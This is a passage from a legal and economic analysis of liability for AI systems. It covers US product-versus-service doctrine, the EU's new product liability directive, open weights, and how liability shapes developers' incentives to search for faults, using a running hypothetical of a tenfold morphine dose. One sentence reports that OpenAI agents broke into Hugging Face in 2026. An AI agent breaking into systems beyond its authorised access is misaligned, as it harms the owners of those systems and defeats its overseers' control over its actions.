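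State governments can also sue a company for deceiving the public. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' main accusation is that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. That accusation concerns what OpenAI told the public, so it can succeed whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

Classifying ChatGPT as a product would be of little use to the insurer in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, which it filed in federal court in Illinois in March 2026. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT helped a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had settled and file many baseless court papers. It accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract and practising law without a licence. Nippon's loss was its legal costs, and strict product liability generally does not cover purely financial losses. The accusation of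 practising law also depends on treating ChatGPT as doing a lawyer's work, which is a service.

Courts can also treat false answers as statements. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), decided on 24 July, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss a defamation claim by the activist Robby Starbuck. Claims Journal (2026) reports that he alleges Google's Bard chatbot spread false accusations of sexual assault against him. His claim did not require Bard to be a product. But defamation law protects reputations, so it does not help a child injured by a false statement about morphine.

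### Does hosting mean service law?

Judges have treated parts of apps from Uber and Character Technologies as products, even though both companies run much of their software on servers they control. Courts therefore do not simply apply service law to hosted AI and product law to AI that someone has bought.

How a hosted system reaches its user may matter more than where the server is. In *Pretrial Order No. 17*, Breyer suggested that Uber's software may not be a product by itself but becomes one when a passenger downloads the app. A nurse who installs a chatbot on a phone has done something similar, unlike a nurse who opens it in a web browser or a hospital that sends prompts through an API and receives only text. If the same model gave the same wrong dose and caused the same injury in each case, the product claim could therefore be stronger for the installed app.

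That would be an odd place to draw the line, because strict liability is meant to put the cost of an injury on the party best able to prevent it, a purpose Breyer also considered. The developer of a hosted model can test it, watch for faults and change it for all users at once. If courts gave this purpose more weight, hosting would strengthen the case for strict liability.

A sale doesn't guarantee that a court will apply product law either. The mushroom encyclopedia was sold in shops, and a company that writes dosing software for a single hospital might persuade a court that it sold programming work. An infusion pump with faulty dosing software is a much clearer case for product law, because the dose setting is part of how a physical device operates. If the pump had delivered ten times the dose shown on its screen, the parents would have little need to argue about ideas and expressions.

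Even then, whether the case is about a product or a service depends on whom the parents sue. Breyer gave the example of an airline passenger injured by a defect in the aircraft. The passenger can bring a strict liability claim against the manufacturer, but not against the airline, which provides transport and is itself a user of the plane. A hospital that treats patients with a defective pump is in much the same position as the airline. The parents could bring a strict liability claim against the pump's maker, but to win against the hospital they would usually have to prove negligence.

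### Free weights and several later modifiers

Developers usually give open weights away, and there appears to be no US ruling on whether released weights are a product.

Open weights fit the definition better than a hosted chatbot in some respects. Users have to download them, and every copy is identical when it leaves the developer. The lack of a price is probably not decisive, because the Restatement covers commercial distribution other than sales, and Breyer treated Uber's free app as a product. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services looks much more like a commercial distributor than a university that publishes a model for other researchers.

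A developer could reply that weights are information and that publishing them is like publishing a book. I find this less convincing for the weights than for the model's answers, because people run weights to get a result rather than read them for ideas. That makes weights more like the pilot's chart. But even if a plaintiff established this, Conway's distinction between defects in the software and the ideas it expresses would still apply.

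The closest guidance on later modifiers comes from the law on components. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* examines whether a developer such as Google can be liable as a component maker when another company builds its language model into a larger system. Judge Conway allowed that claim against Google to proceed. Under the Restatement, a component's supplier is liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google was closely involved with Character Technologies. An open-weight developer that has never heard of an integrator cannot have participated in its work, so the plaintiff would have to show that the weights were defective when released.

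In the hospital example, where a small software company fine-tuned an open-weight model, the model's developer has a good defence if the original model handles children's doses correctly. If the original model makes the same mistake, the developer can still argue that a general-purpose model is not defective merely because it is unsuitable for one specialised task. The software company that sold the assistant has a weaker defence because it chose the task, and because the seller of a finished product is generally liable for defects in its components as well as its own mistakes. The parents would therefore probably sue that company first, though it may have little money or insurance.

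This is harder when several people have modified the model. One person might fine-tune it, another remove its safeguards, and a third compress it before the software company finds it. Courts often ask whether the original maker could have foreseen a change. Developers of open weights usually expect and encourage fine-tuning, so they could not easily call it unforeseeable. But a plaintiff who blames the developer for safeguards that did not survive modification would also need to identify a feasible design in which they would have survived, and current methods may not provide one.

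A failure-to-warn claim avoids that problem, because the developer could have stated on the model's page that it had not tested the model on drug doses. The software company would have seen this warning, but the nurse would not have. A court might find that warning the company was enough, because the company was better placed to judge the risk and to tell its customers.

Many open-weight licences disclaim all liability. The child never agreed to the licence, and under the Restatement such a disclaimer does not bar an otherwise valid product claim for physical injury. The disclaimer could still prevent the software company from recovering its losses from the developer after compensating the family.

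The parents would find strict liability hardest to prove if the hospital had downloaded and fine-tuned the model itself. No company would have sold a finished assistant, and the hospital would be providing medical care, which is a service. Their only strict liability claim would be against the model's developer, which could blame the hospital's changes. They would probably have to show instead that the hospital was careless in letting nurses use the model before testing it on children's doses.

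## EU law: hosted software as a product and the exemption for open source

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product. According to its preamble, this applies whether the software is stored on a device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription service. The preamble also gives AI systems as an example of software and treats their providers as manufacturers. A developer therefore can't avoid strict liability in the EU by keeping its model on its own servers. If the child who received the tenfold morphine dose had been in a European hospital, the parents' lawyers could probably have skipped most of the argument about whether software is a product.

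Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which the EU's 27 member states must write into their national law, replaces a directive from 1985. It was disputed whether software counted as a product under the 1985 directive (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The new rules cover products that first reach the EU market, or first enter use there, from 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products. The new directive originally said "after 9 December", which left products released on that day under neither directive. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December".

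The start date is easy to apply to an infusion pump but harder to apply to an existing chatbot that its developer keeps changing. Under the preamble, a product counts as new when a software update, or an AI system's continuous learning, substantially modifies it. A developer that replaces the whole model behind its chatbot in 2027 has probably supplied a new product, but rewording a few of the chatbot's instructions is probably not a substantial enough change.

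A version of the mushroom-book problem remains, because the preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that a wrong morphine dose is likewise only wrong information. The parents could reply that the software produced the dose by running, that nobody wrote it down for publication, and that the preamble says software can cause damage "through its execution". Their reply seems stronger, but the text does not settle the point.

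### Which injuries and which companies

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, which could be very important in chatbot cases. It also covers damage to property, unless the property was used only for work, and the loss of data not used for work. According to Januschewsky, the old €500 deduction for property damage disappears. Only people can claim, not companies, and financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business that sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money.

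The main defendant is the manufacturer, which can be the company that developed the product or a company that put its name on a product made by someone else. The maker of a defective component can be liable too. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A distributor becomes liable if no responsible company in the EU can be found and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. When several companies are liable, the injured person can demand the full amount from any of them.

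Some of these categories fit physical goods better than software. For example, the last party a claimant can turn to before distributors is a "fulfilment service provider", which stores, packs or dispatches goods, and nobody does that for a chatbot. If an American or Chinese developer offers a chatbot directly to Europeans, there may be no importer either, so the parents might have to enforce a judgment abroad. The directive also does not specify whether a repository such as Hugging Face is a distributor of the commercial weights it hosts.

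The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and its preamble treats products made for a publicly funded service as commercial. A hospital that downloads a model and fine-tunes it for its wards could therefore be strictly liable in Europe, whereas in the United States it would probably face only a negligence claim. A hospital that only uses an assistant is not its manufacturer, and Januschewsky says the same of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT. The directive does not say how much customisation makes a user a manufacturer.

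### Court-ordered evidence and presumptions

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A notice that the assistant makes mistakes does not make an unsafe product safe. The parents must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in two ways.

The first is disclosure. If the parents present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, such as the child's chart and a screenshot of the answer, the court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence. The defendant may also have to create new documents, such as a list of all the dosing complaints a developer has received. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. Defendants can also request evidence, such as the rest of a claimant's conversation with a chatbot.

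The duty to disclose evidence is a large change in parts of Europe, though American litigants are used to broad discovery. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Belgium's government has acknowledged the duty goes beyond the country's existing rules. The law firm also warns that many member states do not protect messages to a company's in-house lawyers from disclosure.

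These orders apply only to evidence held by a party to the case. The directive leaves disclosure by anyone else to national law. This matters most with open weights, where a cloud host that the parents have no reason to sue may hold the only copy of the nurse's prompt. The directive also does not address what happens if a developer routinely deleted the prompt before anyone complained.

The second kind of help is a set of presumptions, which the defendant can try to rebut:

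| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence that it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
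| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

According to the preamble, a product that cannot log its operation breaks a safety rule if another law requires it to do so. This would help the parents when no record exists, but only if such a law covered the assistant.

The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A tenfold error by software sold for calculating doses is fairly similar. The developer of a general chatbot would argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes and that a nurse should check the answer.

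The last presumption is probably the most useful for AI. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of the complexity that can make proof too difficult, and a claimant can show that difficulty without explaining how the system works. The parents would still need evidence that a defect was likely. One wrong answer might not be enough, but it would help a lot if an expert reproduced the error in repeated tests, which is easier with open weights.

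### Why continuing control matters more for a hosted model

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software still within its control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Software counts as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer can supply updates for it.

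Suppose an assistant calculates doses correctly when it launches, but an update a year later makes it drop decimal points. A developer that hosts the assistant is responsible for the new defect. If a hospital instead downloaded the weights and another company's fine-tuning caused the error, the model's developer can argue that the weights it released were not defective.

The directive does not itself require anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer can be liable for harm that an update would have prevented. The preamble mainly discusses security holes, but the binding text refers more broadly to safety, which could cover errors such as wrong doses. The preamble excuses the manufacturer if the owner failed to install an update. The developer of a hosted model rarely has this excuse, because it installs the updates itself.

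A manufacturer has a defence if the best scientific and technical knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. Continuing control also extends the period over which that knowledge is assessed, because under the preamble the period includes the whole time the manufacturer controls the product. The company's actual knowledge is irrelevant, so it gains nothing under this test by ignoring its own incident reports.

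Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2027, researchers publish a test in June that reveals its decimal errors, and a child is injured in September. A developer that hosts the model could not rely on the state of knowledge in January as a defence, but one that published the weights and kept no control over the copies might be able to. Member states can remove this defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to do so.

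It is unclear whether an open-weight developer gives up control. The developer can upload corrected weights, as Microsoft did with Phi-4, so it literally has the ability to supply updates. But it cannot install them on users' machines, and a correction may not work on a fine-tuned copy. A sensible reading would hold a commercial developer responsible for failing to publish a necessary fix, but not for a user's failure to install it.

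An injured person has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to sue also generally expires ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. If the parents spend years finding out which model the hospital's assistant used, the ten-year period will keep running even though the three-year period may not have started.

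### What counts as exempt open source

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The preamble describes free and open-source software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, copy, distribute, study and change it. Posting such software on an open repository is not in itself a commercial activity, and supply by a non-profit usually isn't either.

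This description does not fit open weights neatly. Weights are not source code, and most developers who publish them keep the training data private. The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions weights when it describes open models, but this directive does not.

Licences that restrict use fit the open-source exemption even less well. If a university publishes a model for anyone to download but forbids using it to calculate drug doses, the model may not count as open source, because the licence does not permit every use.

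The university would probably still be safe from strict liability, because under the directive a product reaches the market only through a commercial activity. A non-commercial developer can use this as a defence whatever its licence says, although it would have to prove that the release was not commercial. A company that supplies weights commercially is covered by the directive even if its licence is completely permissive.

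Under one fairly clear test in the preamble, supply is commercial if the developer charges for the software, or receives personal data that it uses for anything except improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A developer that requires people to give their names and email addresses to download a model, and uses these for marketing, probably loses the exemption.

This test could discourage a non-commercial developer from collecting evidence of failures. Suppose the university offers its model on condition that users send back their conversations, so that it can find dosing errors. Those conversations may contain personal data, and making answers more accurate is not clearly an improvement in "security", so the university might lose its exemption by trying to make the model safer. Voluntary incident reports should be less of a problem, since users get the model whether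 or not they send any.

The exemption is hardest to apply to a company that gives away weights to support its business. The directive says that free supply can be commercial, and its preamble gives the example of products supplied as part of a sponsoring campaign. A company that publishes a model to attract customers to its paid hosting is doing something similar. It is less clear how a court would treat a small experimental model that a company's research team publishes with no paid version. Januschewsky, who makes software in Austria, does not expect the exemption to cover a free tool on a company's website, but is not certain.

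The directive does not define commercial activity. The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products, gives more guidance, including the example of a developer that intends to make money from related services. Courts could use that guidance, but the directive does not require them to.

### Exempt weights in a paid product

Suppose a small software company builds its hospital assistant on the university's exempt weights. According to the preamble, the company can be liable for a defect in those weights, but the university cannot. PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026) describes the same division of liability in the German bill.

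If the weights came from a commercial supplier instead, the parents could sue both companies. The supplier would have a defence if the fault lay in the design of the finished assistant. The table shows who could face a strict liability claim in each of the four cases. In all of them, the parents could also sue the hospital for carelessness under national law.

| How the hospital gets the assistant | Model's developer | Company selling the assistant | Hospital |
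|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the developer's hosted chatbot | Yes | None involved | No |
| Buys an assistant built on commercial weights | Yes, if the weights were defective | Yes | No |
| Buys an assistant built on exempt weights | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-tunes exempt weights itself | No | None involved | Possibly, as a manufacturer for its own use |

The European Union says the exemption is meant to protect research and innovation. A university that publishes a model earns nothing from the hospital's purchase, does not know about it, and could not easily buy insurance against every possible use. If it were strictly liable for harm from all of them, it might stop publishing. The software company chose to use the model for drug doses, could have tested it for that purpose, and can include the cost of insurance in its price.

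The company may, however, have neither money nor insurance. The directive does not let it limit its liability towards the child, but that helps the child little if the company is bankrupt. Member states may set up compensation schemes for such cases, but do not have to. The company also cannot use the directive to recover its costs from the university. A special rule lets small suppliers of software components agree with their business customers that the customers will not pass on the cost of a claim to them, but it does not protect a small company that builds on someone else's model.

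Because the exemption leaves the parents with no claim against the university under the directive, they also can't use the directive's disclosure rules to obtain the university's training and test records. The software company may never have seen those records either. It could face a presumption that the assistant was defective and have very little evidence to rebut it.

How serious this gap is depends on whether courts treat releases by large companies as commercial. If they do, which seems the better reading, most exempt developers will be universities, non-profits and hobbyists. Suing them would rarely pay for a child's lifelong care, so compulsory insurance for companies that sell medical assistants would probably help more than ending the exemption. If courts exempt large companies too, the objection is much stronger, because an injured person could not bring a strict liability claim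 against the party with the most money and the best knowledge of the model.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The exemption does not prevent the parents from suing the university for negligence under national law, but they would have to prove carelessness without the help that the product rules give claimants.

A second proposed law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made such claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused a system's harmful output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the European Parliament that the Commission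 had supported the proposal but that national governments were reluctant, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026).

Socialist and Green members want the Commission to bring liability rules back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that AI companies should pay for the damage their products cause, just as the maker of an exploding phone charger must. The new product rules already largely require this for physical injuries. The argument for restoring liability rules is stronger for harms the product rules leave out, such as discrimination, and for careless use of AI by a hospital or employer.

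Van Sparrentak also wants the law to cover testing and development. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face could not claim compensation for this under the product rules because it is a company, and the rules may not apply at all to a model its developer has not yet released.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. But Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, pointed out that its fines can punish a company without compensating the person it harmed. Soares also reports that Benifei is concerned victims will struggle to prove fault and causation when an AI system acts autonomously.

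### Which countries have changed their law

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the product rules into national law. At least four had done so by early December. Reed Smith counted Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished in its late-summer survey. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and it was officially published on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), describes the law as the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989.

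Other countries will probably be late. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament in October, but Januschewsky found no government bill there by 4 December. Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain, though some of them may have moved since. The firm also found that the national drafts differ. For example, Finland and Sweden use a less demanding phrase than "excessive difficulties", which could help claimants benefit from the last presumption in the table above. The directive generally forbids stricter or looser national rules, so courts may have to decide whether this wording is allowed.

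A delay matters to an injured person because, under general EU law, people usually cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a chatbot released in January 2027 injures someone in Spain before Spain has changed its law, a Spanish court would have to interpret the existing law in line with the directive as far as it can. If that is impossible, the injured person may have to seek compensation from the Spanish state for its delay.

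## How liability changes the incentive to look for faults

A company that must pay for the harm its AI system causes has a reason to find faults before they injure anyone. It may also have a reason not to look, because a plaintiff's lawyers can use whatever it finds to show that it knew of the danger. Economists and lawyers have studied this conflict for decades, mostly in cases involving drugs, chemicals and cars.

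### What economic theory predicts

In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) asked when liability leads a firm to spend the right amount on learning about its own risks. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger. It therefore gains from any investigation that prevents more harm than it costs, so its incentive matches society's interest. Under negligence, the incentive can be just as good if courts ask whether the firm should have investigated, but if they ask only whether it acted sensibly given what it knew, the firm can use its ignorance as a defence.

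*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models what happens if the law makes firms publish whatever they learn about their products' risks. Each firm can pay to find out how dangerous its product is. When disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good news and withhold bad news. Buyers only partly distrust a silent firm, because it may never have tested. Compulsory disclosure prevents firms from hiding bad news, so testing is worth less to them and fewer firms test.

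Suppose a firm would earn $12m if a test showed its product was safe and $4m if buyers learned it was dangerous, and that both results are equally likely. Under compulsory disclosure, an untested product earns $7.5m and a tested one earns $8m on average, so the test is worth $0.5m. Under voluntary disclosure, a silent firm earns a little less, say $7m. A firm that tests can publish a good result and earn $12m or hide a bad one and earn $7m, an average of $9.5m, so the test is worth $2.5m. If the test costs $1m, the firm runs it only when it is allowed to hide the result.

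Firms that have tested still reveal more under compulsory disclosure, so Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society. They reach the same conclusion under negligence, because firms in their model take just enough care to avoid liability, so buyers still bear the harm. Under strict liability, the two rules work equally well, because buyers who expect full compensation don't need to know how dangerous the product is, and its price already reflects the risk.

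That last result is unlikely to hold for a medical assistant. Money cannot fully compensate a child for brain damage, and a hospital that knew its assistant mishandled decimals could have a pharmacist check every dose. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that information matters more when users can take precautions, such as taking a drug only with meals. They add that compulsory disclosure would have no drawback if regulators could specify exactly which tests firms must run, but regulators rarely know enough to do this. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A compulsory test for AI models could similarly omit children's doses.

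### A simple model

The following model puts the two opposing incentives into one calculation. All the numbers are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | Probability that the system has a serious fault | 0.2 |
| *h* | Harm the fault causes if nobody fixes it | $50m |
| *k* | Cost of looking for the fault | $1m |
| *f* | Cost of fixing it | $5m |
| *s* | Share of the harm that a fix prevents | Varies |
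| *a* | Share of the harm that victims recover if the firm did not know | Varies |
| *b* | Share they recover if the firm did know | Varies |

A firm that does not look expects to pay *d* × *a* × *h*. A firm that looks pays *k* for certain. If it finds the fault, it also pays *f* for the fix and compensation for the harm that the fix comes too late to prevent, which is *b* × (1 − *s*) × *h*. It therefore looks only if:

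*d* × (*a·h* − *f* − *b*(1 − *s*)*h*) > *k*

If a fix prevents all the harm (*s* = 1), a firm that finds and fixes a fault has no victims to sue it, so it searches only if *a* is more than 0.2. A search costs $1m and finds a fault one time in five, so each fault costs $5m on average to find and another $5m to fix. The firm gains from searching only if a fault it didn't know about would cost it more than $10m, a fifth of the harm.

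Now suppose a fix prevents only half the harm, because many people are injured before it reaches them. Also suppose that victims recover 30% of their losses if the firm did not know about the fault and 60% if it did.

| The firm's choice | Average cost to the firm | Average cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Does not look | $3m | $10m |
| Looks, and fixes any fault | $5m | $7m |

Looking for faults would save society $3m on balance but cost the firm an extra $2m, so the firm doesn't look. If victims always recovered their full losses (*a* = *b* = 1), the firm's costs would equal society's and it would look.

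The firm in this example has two reasons not to look. Knowing about a fault doubles what it pays for each injury, and victims recover little even then. Removing the penalty for knowledge would not be enough, because if *a* and *b* were both 0.3, looking would save the firm $0.5m but cost $1m. With equal shares, the firm would look only if victims recovered more than 40%.

### Why knowing can cost more than not knowing

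A firm's research may give victims proof they would otherwise lack. Wagner (1997) reports in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. She blames this partly on the rule that victims must produce scientific evidence that a product caused their illness. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do that research, but if it does none, victims are unlikely to prove their case. Courts also did not reliably protect manufacturers that had tested their products well.

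Wagner limits this argument to harms that take a long time to appear and could have several causes, such as cancer. It therefore applies less to the morphine overdose, since the child stopped breathing properly soon after the dose and the chart shows how much the nurse gave. It applies better to a chatbot that gradually worsens a user's delusions, because the user may already have been ill and the developer may hold the only data that could show whether such conversations make people worse.

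Records of a known danger can also lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a description of a car accident. In some versions, the manufacturer had compared the cost of a safety improvement with the injuries it would prevent, and decided against the improvement. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had made this comparison. They awarded larger sums if it had put a higher value on safety, apparently because they used its figure as a starting point. Viscusi also found, in *Punitive Damages*, that mock jurors punished companies for weighing risk against cost, although the amounts varied with how lawyers presented the analysis.

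These experiments are good evidence that knowing about a fault is expensive for a company that decides not to fix it. They are weaker evidence about a company that found the fault, fixed it promptly and was sued by someone injured in the meantime. Jurors might well be more sympathetic to that company, in which case *b* could be lower than *a*.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's legal exposure by showing that it took reasonable care. It cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good documentation can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. OpenAI used its records this way in its answer to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents, where it said that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing before release, including tests related to users' mental health.

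Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that a company can point to its diligence, but expects liability to discourage investigation on balance. The two views are compatible because a passed test helps the defence, while an unanswered warning helps the plaintiff. A company must decide whether to look for faults before it knows which kind of record it will create. It may therefore choose standard tests that it expects to pass rather than an open-ended search for complaints about wrong doses.

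Replacing negligence with strict liability would only partly solve this problem. Ramakrishnan points out that evidence of bad conduct would still allow punitive damages and probably encourage juries to award more for pain and suffering. Victims would still have to prove that the product caused the injury, so a firm could gain by not producing that proof. Strict liability brings *a* and *b* close to 1 only if victims can find out which system failed and show what it did.

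### The incentive under each deployment mode

The deployment mode changes how much it costs to look for faults, how much harm a fix can prevent and how easily a victim can trace a fault to the developer. In the table below, *d*, *h* and *f* stay the same, and the other numbers are again invented. A negative figure means looking would leave the developer worse off.

| Deployment mode | *k* | *s* | *a* | *b* | Developer's gain from looking | Society's gain |
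|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | $0.5m | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | $0.9m | $7.5m |
| Product sale | $1m | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −$2m | $3m |
| Open weights | $1m | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −$2.2m | $1m |

The developer of a hosted service can search logs it already has and can change the model for every user at once. Fixing a fault promptly leaves few later victims, so the developer has less to fear from knowing about it. The main threat to the developer's incentive to look for faults is a contract that forbids it from storing conversations. If the developer had to recruit hospitals for a special study instead, and this raised the cost of the search, *k*, above $1.4m, it would stop looking, even though society would still gain from the search until the cost reached $8m.

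For a sold product, the incentive to look for faults depends heavily on the design. A car that reports crashes and accepts remote software updates is close to the hosted case, while a disconnected hospital server is much further from it. Clear product law can partly make up for a weaker incentive. The maker in the table would look for faults if it expected victims to recover more than half of their losses even when it did not know of the fault.

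An open-weight developer has the weakest incentive of the three to look for faults, because victims may never discover whose model they used and many copies will never receive the fix. Even if a researcher reported the fault for free, fixing it would cost the developer $5m and save it only $1.5m in compensation. A court could also later hold the developer's knowledge of the fault against it, which is a reason not to offer a reporting form. However, an open-weight developer relies less on its own search, because anyone can test the weights.

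Liability could also affect how developers choose to release a model. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish weights that criminals could use in a cyberattack. Victims would find it harder to prove which model the attackers used if the weights were public than if the attackers had used an API that kept logs, so the developer may face less liability for the riskier release. He thinks negligence law partly corrects this, because a jury could find the decision to publish careless. But that works only if the victims can identify the model.

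### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out reputation. A developer that finds its own faults may keep hospitals as customers for longer. But if it publishes them, it may look worse than a competitor that never checked, because the public tends to see the number of reported faults, not the share that each company found.

Insurance can also weaken the incentive to look for faults. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) shows that an insured firm may prefer not to learn about its risks even if the information is free. A firm that doesn't know whether its product is dangerous can buy cover at an average price. If it investigates first, it may learn that it has to pay much more. Insurers can reduce this problem by raising the price after claims, as they often do at annual renewal. They could also ask for evidence of testing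 before offering cover.

A firm with little money may ignore the risk even without insurance. Suppose the small company that sells the morphine assistant has only $2m. It can't lose more than that, whatever a court awards, so a one-in-five chance of a fault costs it at most $0.4m on average. It would not spend $1m looking for the fault, even if the law entitled victims to full compensation.

Regulators can require companies to look for faults even when liability discourages it. Ramakrishnan notes that US agencies can demand tests or reports from makers of vehicles, chemicals and consumer goods, but that developers of general AI models have no comparable regulator. Laws in California and New York now require frontier developers to adopt safety protocols, but these laws concern catastrophic risks and would probably not lead anyone to check a dose calculator.

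A company can rely less on staying ignorant of faults when its staff speak out. An engineer who emails a manager about wrong doses gives the company knowledge it did not ask for, and may later tell a journalist or a court. This gives the company more reason to look for faults early, but it might also discourage staff from putting their concerns in writing.

The people who use an AI system can also look for faults. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models a professional, such as a doctor, who decides whether to check an AI system's advice, and a developer who decides how much to spend on making the system accurate. If the doctor is liable, she has more reason to check, but the developer has less reason to improve the system. If the developer is liable, these incentives are reversed. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that holding the doctor liable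 can be better only if it leads to more checking. A more accurate system can even do harm if it leads doctors to stop checking while their checks are still worthwhile.

Liability most directly affects the incentive to look for faults in open-weight models, because the hospital or integrator may be the only party with a log. Making them liable gives them a reason to examine it. But a nurse with eight patients may not be able to check every answer, and no hospital can retrain the model as easily as its developer can.

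### Making ignorance more expensive

Holding firms liable for what they should have known is one way to counter the incentive not to look. This raises *a*, the share that victims recover when the firm did not know. In the main example, where *b* is 0.6 and a fix prevents half the harm, the firm starts looking once *a* rises above 0.5.

US courts have long applied this idea to manufacturers. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Clarence Borel, an insulation worker who had developed asbestosis and mesothelioma. The court held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge of an expert in its field, keep up with scientific discoveries and test its product. The developer of an AI medical assistant could face a similar argument that any expert would have tested the system on children's doses. The EU's state-of-knowledge defence likewise does not depend on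 what the manufacturer actually knew.

The weakness of this approach is that the victim has to prove what a proper search would have found. An expert can run the test for a decimal error now and show that the model fails it, but a proper study of gradual psychological harm might have taken years and given an unclear answer. If the victim can't show what the study would have found, the firm still benefits from not having done it.

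The law treats deliberate ignorance more harshly than ordinary carelessness. *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (Sarch, 2019) explains that criminal courts may treat someone who deliberately stayed ignorant as if they had known, because if ignorance were always an excuse, people could commit crimes safely by avoiding the facts.

The US Supreme Court applied this idea to a company in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. A manufacturer had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without telling the lawyer about the copying. The court held that deliberate ignorance requires more than carelessness. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact is true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

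An AI company would meet this test if its managers suspected that the assistant was giving wrong doses and cancelled a review to avoid finding out. A company that had never thought about doses would not meet it, and one that deleted its logs after 30 days for ordinary privacy reasons probably wouldn't either. The doctrine therefore deals with the worst conduct but does little about firms that never look for faults. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2024) addresses this problem by proposing a new role for tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) when companies avoid liability by controlling scientific knowledge about their products.

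Legislators could instead add a penalty for failing to investigate. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that loses a lawsuit could pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent investigators. In the main example, the firm would investigate only if this penalty added more than $10m to the cost of an undiscovered fault. He doubts that any penalty could fully correct the incentives, and concludes that the law should require frontier developers to investigate, with outsiders checking that they do. I think he is right about faults that could bankrupt a developer. For smaller and more common faults, the penalty could give developers much of the incentive they need to investigate, if victims can trace the faults.

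### Protecting those who report

The opposite approach is to reduce the legal risk of finding faults by limiting how regulators or courts can use what a company learns. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) considers offering AI companies immunity from liability if they accept measures such as outside audits and public disclosure.

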